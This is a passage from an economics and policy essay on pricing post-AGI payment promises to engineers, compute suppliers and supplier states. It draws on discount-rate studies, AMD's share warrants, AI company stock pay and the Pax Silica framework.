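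None of these offers comes close to making up for the $6 million in company pay that the engineer in the earlier example gave up over four years. That pay would certainly quadruple her wealth, which is two doublings. A $50 million promise would match that only if it had about a 43% chance of being paid. At an 8% chance, the government would have to promise her about $67 trillion. Even if she trusted the government completely, it would have to promise her nearly $12 billion, because the project itself will probably fail. The original promise could make up for a pay gap of about $150,000 a year, and salary would have to cover the rest of any larger gap.

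The promise also looks worse to a government that fully intends to pay. It expects to pay 0.2 × 0.8 × $50 million = $8 million, yet the engineer, who doubts the promise, values it at only $0.6 million. The government should prefer the promise to cash only if paying a dollar after success is less of a burden than paying about seven cents today. That could be true if it expects vast profits or has no cash, but the condition is hard to meet.

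The calculation treats the $50 million as a single payment and ignores tax and the delay before the money arrives. It also counts only the engineer's savings as wealth, although her future earnings are a kind of wealth too. Starting wealth strongly affects the result. If she had $20 million instead of $2 million, she would value the same promise at $2.1 million. The calculation also assumes logarithmic utility, and a more cautious person would value the promise at less.

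### How much money will matter after AGI

In the example so far, the engineer has $2 million whether or not AGI is built. But if the project succeeds and the order survives, she might become much richer even without the claim, through cheaper goods, public payments or her other investments.

Suppose she would be ten times richer. The payment would then raise her wealth from $20 million to $70 million, which is only 1.8 doublings, and an 8% chance of that is worth 0.145 of a doubling. A sure $0.25 million today would give her about 0.17 of a doubling in the 84% of cases where she has only $2 million and almost nothing in the 16% where she has $20 million, which also averages roughly 0.145. So the promise is worth about $0.25 million instead of $0.6 million. If she could invest the sure sum and it also grew tenfold, the promise would be worth only about $0.21 million.

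The claim also insures her against losing her job to AGI, but this adds little to its value. If success would leave her with $0.5 million instead of $2 million, the promise is worth about $0.65 million, barely more than before. The insurance adds so little because it pays only half the time, while savings would protect her whether or not the government kept its word. At an honour probability of 0.9, the insurance would raise the promise's value from about $1.2 million to about $1.4 million.

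A much larger bonanza could make the payment almost irrelevant. Bostrom observes that someone who owned ten solar systems could satisfy most personal wants about as well as someone who owned 1,000 galaxies. The engineer might get ten solar systems even if she had invested nothing, because if one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everybody now alive could have that much. On this view, she should take the company's salary and enjoy it before AGI arrives, since afterwards she will be able to satisfy most of her wants without the payment.

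However, Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt this. The bonanza may never come, or others may turn out to have a claim to the same resources. States, charities and people who are generous today might also behave differently after such an enormous change.

Some wants are also positional, which means they depend on having more than other people. AGI could make good houses cheap for everybody without creating more houses on the best beach. An engineer who cares about such things will still want money, but she will also care how much others have. If the government promises a thousand engineers $50 million each, each can outbid the rest of the population but not the other engineers.

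Extra money can also stay valuable to someone with altruistic aims. An engineer who wants to pay for other people's medical treatment may get nearly as much good from the second $25 million as from the first, so she might value the promise at close to its expected value of $4 million. Forethought gives the related example of a philanthropist who wants to improve the course of AI and buys options on AI companies, which pay most when AI is advancing fastest and donations do the most good. But an altruist may prefer cash now if she thinks influencing how companies build AGI is more useful than anything she could buy afterwards.

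The fear of being left with nothing may matter more than any of these motives. Bostrom suggests that even someone who would be well provided for may find little comfort beforehand in the thought of a stranger giving away solar systems. A visible stake in an AGI company could be more reassuring, and she would enjoy watching its price rise. If this fear drives contributors, a modest payment they firmly expect should attract more of them than a vast one they doubt.

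### When uncertainty makes a deal easier

Risk lowers the promise's value to the engineer because she would otherwise have a safe salary. But an agreement can reduce risk for parties who are already gambling on AGI, and both may gain a great deal from it.

Forethought gives the example of an agreement between the United States and China. Each has 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take almost everything. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

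Forethought assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, so an even gamble on 10,000 units or 1 is worth only 100 units to each. That is the halfway point on a logarithmic scale, because 100 is a hundred times 1 and 10,000 is a hundred times 100. The agreement gives each power about 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Two powers that cared only about the average would see little difference between the gamble and the agreement, because the gamble's expected value is also about 5,000.

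Since each side needs only 100 units to be as well off as with the gamble, 200 of the 10,000 would satisfy both. The other 9,800 are a surplus they can divide however they like. The surplus shrinks as the contest becomes more lopsided. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning, it would need 3,981 units to give up the gamble and China would need about 2.5, leaving a surplus of 6,016. At 99%, the surplus is 879. An equal split leaves both sides at least as well off as the gamble if each has at least about an 8% chance of winning.

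This is also why Forethought thinks they should agree early. Suppose the odds are even today, but news next year will make one side or the other a 90% favourite, with equal probability. The surplus will then fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side is ahead. Forethought shows that waiting lowers the expected surplus whatever the starting odds, provided both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally. The side that is ahead may be tempted to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

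The example assumes that both sides will keep the agreement. If one side might break it and leave the other with 1 unit, the side at risk would need more than about a 54% chance of getting its 5,000 units to prefer the agreement to the original gamble. This extension of Forethought's numbers shows that the agreement needs fairly good enforcement, but not perfect enforcement, to be worth signing. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement that good is possible, but is "more hopeful than not".

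Some contributors are in a similar position to the two powers. A state that makes chip equipment but has no AGI project of its own risks ending up with very little, so a share in somebody else's project could make its future safer. The same goes for two engineers at rival companies who each own shares only in their employer. In one of Forethought's smaller examples, one of two people will end up with 100 units and the other with 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. If they pool everything, each gets 62.5 for certain. Forethought assumes a somewhat milder aversion to risk in this example, which makes the gamble worth about 56 to each person, so pooling gains them around 11%. That is still worthwhile, but the two powers gain far more because the loser would otherwise be left with almost nothing.

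A contributor taking on new risk can pass some of it to somebody who minds it less. Forethought illustrates this with Annie, who cares only about the average amount she gets, and Bob, who has logarithmic utility. Each has an equal chance of ending up with 100 units, if the economy grows enormously, or 10, if it doesn't. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 if the growth happens and that she will pay him 8 if it doesn't. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66 units, and Bob's certainty equivalent rises from about 32 to 35.5.

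The engineer could do something similar by selling half of her claim to an investment fund. That half has an expected payment of $2 million, so a fund that shared her estimates and could spread its risks might pay $1.5 million for it. The cash and her remaining claim to $25 million would together be worth about $2.1 million to her, compared with $0.6 million if she kept the whole claim, and the government would owe no more than before.

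The fund would also have to trust the government, so selling the claim doesn't solve the problem of a low honour probability. The engineer might also sell too cheaply. Forethought notes that Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers to a few insiders for trivial sums. A promisor could reduce this danger by limiting how much of a claim each person could sell.

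### How people have valued delayed and risky pay

No one has measured how engineers value a payment that depends on AGI. The closest evidence comes from people who chose between money now and money later, and from estimates of what shares are worth to employees.

The United States ran a very large test of this kind when it cut its armed forces after the Cold War. In *The Personal Discount Rate*, Pleeter and Warner (2001) studied more than 65,000 departing service members who could take either a lump sum or annual payments. Someone with ten years of service could take a quarter of her final basic pay every year for 20 years, or one and a half years' basic pay at once. The lump sum was the better choice only for someone who discounted later money by more than 17% a year. Most people took the lump sum anyway, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion.

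From these choices, Pleeter and Warner estimated personal discount rates ranging from zero to over 30% a year. Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2017), in *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments*, put the average at 12–13% after inflation. They also give averages of above 10% for officers and above 30% for enlisted personnel, which are hard to reconcile with an overall average of 12–13%.

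Discount rates estimated from a later choice were much lower. Between 2001 and 2007, service members in their fifteenth year of service could take $30,000 immediately or a more generous pension. Simon, Warner and Pleeter (2015), in *Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness*, estimated discount rates of about 7% for enlisted personnel and 2–4.3% for officers. People with more education or higher scores on the military's aptitude test tended to have lower rates.

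Horowitz and colleagues think that circumstances explain much of the difference. The earlier programme came suddenly, during a recession, and many of those leaving needed cash until they found other work. In the later one, people had time to plan and kept their jobs. Savings habits also support the lower rates. A third of the enlisted personnel and over half of the officers in the later data put money into a retirement plan without government matching contributions, although its investments returned only about 3–5% a year after inflation.

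An AI engineer with savings and a choice of employers is probably more like the officers in the later study than like somebody who has suddenly lost her job. But a government could push her towards the higher rates by paying her so little that she struggled with her mortgage. So a decent salary, besides its own value, would help make the promise more attractive.

The engineer's example left out the delay, which these rates can account for. If she expects to wait ten years and discounts at 5.7% a year, the average that Horowitz and colleagues take from the later study, the $50 million is equivalent to about $29 million today. The promise is then worth $0.49 million to her instead of $0.6 million. At 12.5%, the $50 million is equivalent to about $15 million and the promise is worth $0.38 million. Even at the higher rate, the wait reduces the promise's value to her less than her doubts about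 whether the government will pay.

She should apply the discount rate and the chance of payment separately. The soldiers were choosing between two payments from an established government, so their discount rates mostly measure impatience and a need for cash. Those rates barely account for the risk that a project might fail or that a promisor might no longer need anybody.

Evidence from teachers seems even less favorable to deferred pay. Illinois let public school employees buy extra pension benefits, and *How Much Are Public School Teachers Willing to Pay for Their Retirement Benefits?* (Fitzpatrick, 2015) estimated that employees would pay only 20 cents on average for an extra dollar of expected benefits. Fitzpatrick concluded that deferred pay may do little to attract employees.

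But Ni, Podgursky and Wang (2022), in *How Much Are Public School Teachers Willing to Pay for Their Retirement Benefits? Comment*, reached a different conclusion after following the same teachers until they retired. The vast majority had bought the upgrade, and those who hadn't would have lost money on it, given when they retired. The teachers may have known their own plans better than an outside observer could. The paper doesn't replace the 20-cent figure, but its results make that figure a poor basis for predicting what engineers would accept. The results also suggest that people look closely at whether they will meet a promise's conditions. An engineer who might leave the project after two years will put little value on a claim that requires staying for four.

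Employee shares and options resemble a post-AGI claim more closely, because their value is uncertain and an employee often has too much of her wealth in them. *The Efficiency of Equity-Linked Compensation* (Meulbroek, 2001) calculates that a manager with all her wealth in an average New York Stock Exchange company would value her options at 70% of their market price. At a fast-growing internet company, she would value them at 53% of their cost to the firm. *Estimating the Cost of Executive Stock Options* (Drobetz, Pensa and Schmid, 2007) uses a similar model of a typical Swiss executive and finds that the discount could exceed 50% even for someone with little aversion to risk.

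These results all come from models built on the assumption that people dislike risk, rather than from records of what managers chose, so they support the engineer's calculation less than they seem to. The engineer's promise is worth only 15% of its expected payment, a much steeper discount than for options, because it will probably pay nothing. The percentages are not exactly comparable, since a market price already allows for some kinds of risk.

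Averages may also mislead a promisor that needs only a few hundred people. Discount rates varied widely among the soldiers, and engineers will differ even more in how likely they think AGI is. An engineer who puts the project's chance of success at 60% instead of 20%, but otherwise agrees with the first engineer, would value the promise at $2.4 million instead of $0.6 million. The people who accept will therefore tend to be patient or already wealthy, and unusually confident that the project will succeed.

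## Setting terms for suppliers of compute

A promisor can ask a compute supplier to wait for some of its money until AGI is built, but probably not for all of it. The supplier has to pay for materials, electricity and loans whether or not the project succeeds, and a single order can cost tens of billions of dollars. An engineer, by contrast, can live on a government salary while she waits.

### Which suppliers can wait

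Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and pay other firms to make them. The most important chip maker is TSMC, which prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines from ASML. Cloud firms such as Amazon and Google buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out computing time. Power companies supply the electricity, and host states provide land and permits.

Suppose a chip designer charges $100 billion for chips that cost it $40 billion to make and deliver. It has to pay TSMC on time, so it needs at least $40 billion in cash and could defer at most its $60 billion profit. A small cloud firm that borrowed to build its data centre could defer much less, because its lenders expect regular payments. A large cloud firm with other profitable businesses could wait longer to be paid. A power company that burns gas would need enough cash to buy its fuel.

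Shareholders also limit how much payment a chip firm can defer. They can buy shares in AI companies themselves, so they have little reason to let the firm bet its profits on AGI for them. Owning the chip firm already gives them much of that bet, because AGI runs on chips and the firm will probably sell more of them if the project succeeds. A claim on AGI would therefore pay out when the firm was already doing well, whereas the engineer's claim would pay out when she may have lost her job. Chip designers may be closer to her position than chip makers are, because AGI in the strict sense could do their work more cheaply, while factories and power stations would take longer to replace.

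A supplier that can sell its compute for cash elsewhere will want a good reason to accept later payment. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the full capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to NDTV Profit's *AMD Taps Anthropic For Next-Gen AI Chips, Plans $5 Billion Investment* (2026). That comes to about $45 billion over three years. A government that wanted Colossus 1 for its AGI project would have to persuade SpaceX to give up this money in return for a promise of payment after AGI is built.

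### How companies already trade compute for shares

Some suppliers accept part of their return later. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, and their contract has at times made some of Microsoft's rights depend on AGI. The laboratories spend part of this investment on using the investors' computers, so the cloud firms in effect supply compute partly in exchange for shares.

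Chip designers have begun to do the same. In July 2026 AMD agreed to sell Anthropic up to two gigawatts of chips and to invest up to $5 billion in the company as it reached deployment milestones. The industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it uses, and one gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes. Reuters' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026) puts the value of the sale in the tens of billions. If it were $40 billion, the deal would resemble AMD taking $35 billion in cash and $5 billion in Anthropic shares. Reuters also reports that Nvidia had been in talks to invest $30 billion in OpenAI.

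AMD was reportedly also discussing a guarantee for Anthropic's future data-centre leases. If AMD gave one and Anthropic then ran out of money, AMD would lose a customer and its investment, and would owe Anthropic's rent. A supplier with several such deals can take on little more risk from a claim that pays only if AI succeeds.

In AMD's best-known deal, the supplier gave the buyer a right to shares, rather than the reverse. In October 2025 AMD granted OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice to American regulators, describes the warrant as an inducement for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement and buy large quantities of chips. OpenAI committed to buying only the first gigawatt of chips. It earns the first shares when AMD delivers that gigawatt, and all of them only if it buys six gigawatts. AMD's share price must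 also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600.

Meta received a warrant of the same size in February 2026, again with a binding order for one gigawatt and a final price threshold of $600, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026).

| Deal | Compute | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google with Anthropic | Cloud computing | Suppliers hold shares in the buyer |
| AMD with Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts of chips | Supplier invests up to $5 billion in the buyer |
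| AMD with OpenAI | Up to 6 gigawatts of chips | Buyer can earn shares in the supplier |
| AMD with Meta | Up to 6 gigawatts of chips | Buyer can earn shares in the supplier |
| SpaceX with Anthropic | All of Colossus 1 | None, since the buyer pays cash |

The warrants have become very valuable on paper. AMD's shares traded near $165 when it announced the OpenAI deal and at around $616 a year later. finanzen.at's *AMD Has Promised OpenAI and Meta Up to 320 Million Shares* (2026) valued the shares under both warrants at about $197 billion at that later price. Seven weeks later, Scott's *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (2026) valued them at about $145 billion. OpenAI and Meta have yet to earn most of these shares. At the lower value, each company would receive about $12 billion in shares for every gigawatt it bought, if it bought all six and AMD's share price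 reached every target. AMD executives have said that a gigawatt can cost tens of billions of dollars, so the warrants could offset a large part of the price.

For a promisor, it matters most who gives a claim to whom. AMD was trying to win business from Nvidia and was willing to pay for a famous customer. A government with a very large order might get similar terms from a challenger, and would then receive a claim on the supplier instead of giving away a claim on AGI. Nvidia has less need to offer such terms, and the owner of a scarce power connection has no need to.

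A project could also reverse AMD's warrant, which rewards the buyer, by giving a chip supplier a right to more of the profits with each gigawatt it delivers. Several of AMD's terms would be worth copying. If AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI has broken it, OpenAI loses its right to shares it has not yet earned but keeps its right to those it could already have bought. The number of shares adjusts if AMD splits its stock, so AMD cannot shrink the claim that way. If AMD's shares ever had no market price, an independent appraiser chosen jointly by AMD's board and OpenAI would value them. An AGI project may well have no traded shares, so it would need such an appraiser from the start. The same appraiser could price the machines that states contribute under Forethought's plan.

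The project should not copy the October 2030 expiry date of OpenAI's warrant. A claim on AGI with that date would be worthless if AGI arrived in 2031. It would also reward a promisor for delaying the announcement of AGI.

### The price of deferring $100 billion

Suppose a supplier delivers $100 billion of compute for an AGI project and receives no cash at all. Its shareholders want an average return of 15% a year, and they expect any payment to come after four years. They will therefore want an expected payment of

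$100 billion × 1.15⁴ = $175 billion.

If the chance of payment, p, is 8%, as in the engineer's example, the government must promise $175 billion ÷ 0.08, or about $2.2 trillion. If the supplier puts the honour probability at 0.9 instead of 0.5, p rises to 14.4% and the promise falls to about $1.2 trillion. The 15% covers only the delay and ordinary business risk, since p already covers failure and default. The calculation assumes that shareholders with many other investments care only about the average payoff, so it is less demanding than the engineer's.

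According to Heffernan (2026), in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*, the four largest cloud firms plan about $730 billion of capital spending this year, much of it on data centres. An order of $100 billion would therefore not be extraordinary, but a promise of $2.2 trillion would be, at three times that total. If the project made a profit of $500 billion a year, it would owe this one supplier all of it for more than four years. At the same rate, the $1 trillion training run that Forethought expects by the end of the decade would require a promise of $22 trillion.

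The terms are also poor for a government that knows it will keep its word. The engineer's estimates imply a 16% chance that the project succeeds and the legal order survives, so the government would expect to pay 16% of $2.2 trillion, or $350 billion, for $100 billion of compute. On average, this is like borrowing at 37% a year. With an honour probability of 0.9, the rate falls to about 18%, still far more than a rich country normally pays. The government might accept that rate for part of the price, since it would have to repay an ordinary loan even if the project failed, but it should first use whatever cash it can raise.

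The table shows how much smaller the promise becomes when the government pays part of the price on delivery.

| Cash on delivery | Deferred | Promise needed if p = 8% | Promise needed if p = 14.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 billion | $2,186 billion | $1,215 billion |
| $40 billion | $60 billion | $1,312 billion | $729 billion |
| $80 billion | $20 billion | $437 billion | $243 billion |
| $90 billion | $10 billion | $219 billion | $121 billion |

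The chip designer with $40 billion of costs could not accept the terms in the first row at any price unless somebody lent it the money. It could barely survive those in the second, and its shareholders would be exchanging a year's profit from a huge order for a claim that will probably pay nothing. The third and fourth rows are much more realistic, and they may cost less than the table suggests because a smaller promise is easier to believe.

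Even a small claim can be awkward to report to shareholders. AMD recorded a charge of about $1.1 billion, or 66 cents a share, for its two warrants in the third quarter of 2026 as deliveries began, although it paid no cash (Colliander, 2026, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*). A supplier that took a risky claim in place of cash would probably also have to report lower earnings.

Forethought's plan would offer a supplier less than this. At the share price in the earlier example, $100 billion of chips would buy 9% of the project, or $45 billion a year if profits were $500 billion. Investors who want a 15% annual return would value a permanent income of $45 billion a year at $300 billion on the day it starts. If it started in four years, the supplier would have to put the chance of being paid at 58% or more to expect to break even. It might accept a lower chance if it expected profits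 to grow far beyond $500 billion, as they could after AGI, but a supplier with ordinary doubts would ask for cash.

### What supplier states could ask for

States can wait longer than firms because they have no shareholders and many can borrow cheaply. At the same p, a state that wanted a return of only 4% a year on $100 billion of compute would need a promise of about $1.5 trillion instead of $2.2 trillion. The Dutch government could therefore pay ASML in cash and hold the claim itself. But Dutch taxpayers would then bear the risk, which a low borrowing rate doesn't reduce.

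Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) describes how American AI laboratories depend on Taiwan for chipmaking, South Korea for high-bandwidth memory, the Netherlands for lithography and Japan for specialty chemicals, while the Gulf states provide energy and capital. These states differ in how much they still control after AGI exists. A country that has shipped its machines controls only the spare parts and servicing, while one that hosts a data centre still has the building on its soil. The last two columns of the table are inferences from these positions, except for discounted equity and protection for Taiwan, which others have proposed.

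| Supplier | Supplies | Still controls after AGI | Could reasonably ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Spare parts, servicing and new machines | Cash for ASML, profit shares for the state, compensation for lost exports |
| Japan | Specialty chemicals | Continuing deliveries | Long-term orders and a small profit share |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Memory for each new generation of chips | Long-term orders and guaranteed computing time |
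| Taiwan | Chip manufacturing | Its factories, if it remains secure | Military protection now and discounted equity |
| Gulf states | Energy, capital and sites | Data centres and power plants on their territory | Shares in return for capital and part of the computing capacity they host |

The Netherlands has the most reason to ask for payment early, because its chipmaking machines last for years and AGI might eventually help others build them. Japan can defer more of its payment, because chip factories continually need more of the chemicals it supplies. A Gulf state physically controls the data centre it hosts, but that may give it little leverage if the chips' owner can disable them remotely.

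Forethought thinks other countries would bargain better with the United States if they formed a coalition first. Besides withholding supplies, they could threaten to stop their citizens from working on American AI projects or to close their markets to American AI. Forethought considers many of these threats unlikely today but more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. The threats may not have to be very credible, because the United States would keep most of the control under Forethought's plan and would lose little by agreeing.

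Europe is some way from forming such a coalition. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens Europe's bargaining power, even though ASML is a bottleneck for the whole industry. The Netherlands could make demands on its own, but it would face American pressure alone.

### What the United States has offered them

Supplier states already have a framework for bargaining. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. By June 2026 its members included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Taiwan has endorsed its principles through a separate arrangement. Saudi Arabia has not joined, but Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*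 notes that it had already negotiated a substantial AI deal with Washington.

Pax Silica members can expect better access to American technology and perhaps more investment. The framework aims to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts with the export rule that the United States withdrew in 2025. The founding declaration also calls for joint investments, according to Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026), the Dutch government predicts more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position.

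None of these benefits is a claim on AGI. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports that the original signatures were non-binding and that the United States and the Netherlands remained in dispute over ASML. In November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed a further declaration in San Francisco, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign it. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together and to set up working groups, for which the declaration proposes five subjects. It includes no share of profits, sum of money or event that would make a payment due.

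A supplier state may benefit from Pax Silica but, like the companies in the Genesis Mission, it has no promise it can enforce. The proposed working group on supply chains would be an obvious place to ask for firmer commitments. Members could start by asking for guaranteed orders and computing time, which are easier to negotiate than a share of profits that many governments do not yet expect.

### Signs of bad terms

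A promisor can learn how credible buyers find its promise from the prices at which suppliers sell their claims. Suppose a supplier defers $20 billion of its price in return for a promise of $437 billion and sells the claim soon afterwards. If the buyer also wants 15% a year and puts p, the chance of payment, at 8%, it will pay about $20 billion, less than five cents for each dollar promised. A price far below the promised sum is therefore normal, but a price far below the amount deferred is a warning sign. If the claim sells for $10 billion, the buyer apparently puts p at only 4%. If it still sees a 16% chance that the project succeeds and the legal order survives, it must see only a 25% chance that the promisor will then honour the promise.

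A supplier that sold its claim might have needed cash quickly, so the promisor should look at several sales before drawing a conclusion. It will see no sales if it bans them. AMD mostly forbids OpenAI to transfer its warrant to outsiders, which keeps OpenAI interested in buying more chips but prevents anyone from observing a market price for the warrant. A project could let each supplier sell, say, a quarter of its claim. The project would then learn something from the price, and the supplier would keep most of its interest in the project's success.

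Late deliveries can also mean that a supplier doubts the promise. If chips are scarce, the supplier will be tempted to put cash customers first. But deliveries may be late for other reasons, such as shortages of electricity, transformers and high-bandwidth memory, which Heffernan lists among the industry's current bottlenecks. The project should check whether cash customers are waiting just as long. If they are getting their chips on time, the project can pay more on delivery or increase the supplier's claim only as chips arrive.

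Some suppliers will ask for control instead of profit, such as a veto over deployment or the ability to switch off their chips. A state might want these powers for its own security even if it expected to be paid. A chip firm has less use for them, so if one accepted a profit share last year but now insists on a veto, it probably doubts that it will be paid. Offering it a larger share would do little to ease that doubt. The promisor would do better to pay more of the price in cash, because giving vetoes to nervous suppliers could leave it unable to run the project.

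## Setting terms for researchers and engineers

A government or charity that wants to build AGI has to recruit from companies that pay their staff largely in shares. The $50 million promised to the engineer is worth about $0.6 million to her today, and it competes with shares that many people in her field have already turned into cash.

### What the companies pay

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. At the time, its staff held options to buy 1.77 billion shares at an average price of $2.91, and the company had set aside another 1.03 billion for them as stock awards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* values all these shares at $232.5 billion, an average of nearly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

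A typical employee has much less. The average includes shares that staff have not yet earned and does not subtract the roughly $5 billion they would have to pay to exercise their options. Early hires also hold far more than recent ones. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* gives two model-based estimates of how the wealth is spread. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and about 5,100 hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, uses a somewhat lower company valuation and estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million in shares they have already earned.

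The cost that Anthropic has yet to record for stock awards is a better guide for someone joining now. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts this at $23.7 billion at the end of June 2026, spread over an average of about 2.1 years. That is roughly $2 million a year for each of 5,300 people. This estimate is crude, because awards vary widely and the workforce was probably smaller in June, but it suggests that the engineer's pay gap of $1.5 million a year is realistic.

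Researchers and engineers also earn salaries. American visa filings listed base pay of about $134,000 to $1.38 million for Anthropic's technical staff, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic cree que los nuevos empleados llegarían a Claude* (2026). OpenAI's reported average of $1.5 million in stock per employee is about 34 times what other large technology companies paid before going public, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. Jacobs also reports that OpenAI expected its total stock pay to grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030. Meta reportedly offered some senior researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and in rare cases as much as $1 billion.

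### Earning a claim and selling it

Employees usually earn their shares gradually, which is called vesting. Most of Anthropic's stock awards vest over four years, and they also depended on the company going public. Someone who leaves halfway through keeps about half. Many technology companies make new staff wait before any shares vest, but OpenAI has reportedly dropped its six-month wait.

Staff also want to be able to sell the shares they have earned. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. Sellers had to have held their shares for two years. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion in 2026 buying back shares from staff. Anthropic let staff other than its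 founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and will let them sell another 35% after it publishes its 2026 results.

A public promise usually offers neither vesting nor an easy way to sell early. It vests only if someone writes a schedule into it, and if it pays only after AGI, the engineer can sell it earlier only to a buyer who trusts the government to pay. Company shares can lose their value too. Many employees of internet companies in the late 1990s had to wait to sell, and the bubble burst before they could. But today's AI staff can sell part of their holdings along the way.

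The engineer would benefit considerably from being able to sell even a small part of her claim. If the promise pays out, the first $45 million will already have made her rich, so the last $5 million matters very little to her. On the earlier assumptions, she should be willing to sell that last $5 million for anything above about $18,000, although its expected payment is $400,000. If the government bought that tenth of her claim for $200,000, the whole offer would be worth about $0.8 million to her instead of $0.6 million. The government would have to pay the $200,000 now, but if it intends to keep its promise, it would otherwise expect to pay $800,000 on that tenth.

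The government should set the dates and prices of such purchases in advance. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that many Anthropic employees must schedule their sales ahead of time so that they can't trade on private information. A secret AGI project has another reason for this rule, because a foreign government could infer from a sudden rush of staff to sell that the project was in trouble.

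### Whether money moves researchers

Meta's offers attracted more than 20 OpenAI employees, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. They were a small fraction of OpenAI's staff of about 4,000, but Meta presumably approached only some of the staff, so it's hard to know how many refused. OpenAI responded with one-off bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, so its managers evidently thought money would help keep people.

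By contrast, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*, Anthropic's chief executive refused to match the tens of millions of dollars that Meta reportedly offered several of his staff, because doing so would be unfair to everybody else. Many reportedly stayed anyway, perhaps out of loyalty to Anthropic's mission, but perhaps also because they expected their shares to rise.

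Anthropic's staff seem to have been confident about their shares. When the company arranged a sale in April 2026, employees offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The price was about $26 a share, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* notes, and seven months later new investors paid $83. The employees' willingness to wait for more money is somewhat encouraging for deferred pay, but they already owned the shares and were waiting for a successful company to grow.

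Money also attracts people an employer may not want. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* that Amodei is worried recruits are coming to Anthropic for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers now ask candidates a blunt question about money. A government that advertised $50 million claims might have the same problem, which would matter more if the project depended on staff who would speak up about danger.

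This evidence is anecdotal. None of these companies offered comparable people different amounts of money and counted who accepted, and Meta's recruits may have wanted its computing power or a more senior job as well. The evidence shows that very large offers persuade some researchers and not others, but not how many would accept a government salary plus a promise of payment after AGI is built.

### Hiring people who are already rich

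The most promising recruits may be people who are already wealthy. Losing $6 million in company pay over four years would be a major sacrifice for an engineer with $2 million, but a relatively small one for someone with $44 million, so a large payment after AGI could more easily make up for it. The table uses the earlier method to show how large the promised payment must be to offset that loss.

| Present savings | Promise needed if p = 8% | Promise needed if p = 14.4% |
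|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $67 trillion | $30 billion |
| $10 million | $3.6 billion | $252 million |
| $44 million | $174 million | $63 million |

At an honour probability of 0.9, p is 14.4%, and $63 million would be enough for the richest of the three recruits even if she cared only about money. Recruits who also wanted to serve their country or make AI safer would accept less.

The calculation works only if she can keep her $44 million when she leaves her company. Many AI employees would have to give up shares that have not vested. A government could therefore recruit when a large block of shares vests, or when restrictions on selling end. At Anthropic, these restrictions last up to 180 days for most holders. The government should also expect wealthy recruits to be harder to keep, because they can afford to resign.

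### Choosing the terms of the claim

A claim can promise a fixed sum or a share of profits. The engineer's claim in the earlier example is a share, so the $50 million is an estimate. If she thinks $10 million and $90 million are equally likely, the uncertainty lowers the claim's value to her from $0.6 million to about $0.5 million. A fixed sum avoids this uncertainty and is harder for the promisor to reduce through accounting. But if AGI makes everybody rich, a fixed $50 million may buy less of what she wants, such as a house on the best beach. A fixed minimum plus a small share of profits would protect her against both low reported profits and a fall in what the fixed sum can buy.

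Individual contributions are hard to measure because research results build on one another, and paying people according to their contribution may lead them to hide ideas to protect their credit. If a thousand engineers split a team award equally, someone whose extra work adds $1 million to the award gets only $1,000 of it. A team award therefore gives people a reason to join but little financial reason to work harder. The project could set each person's claim by seniority and length of service, and reward exceptional work with ordinary cash bonuses.

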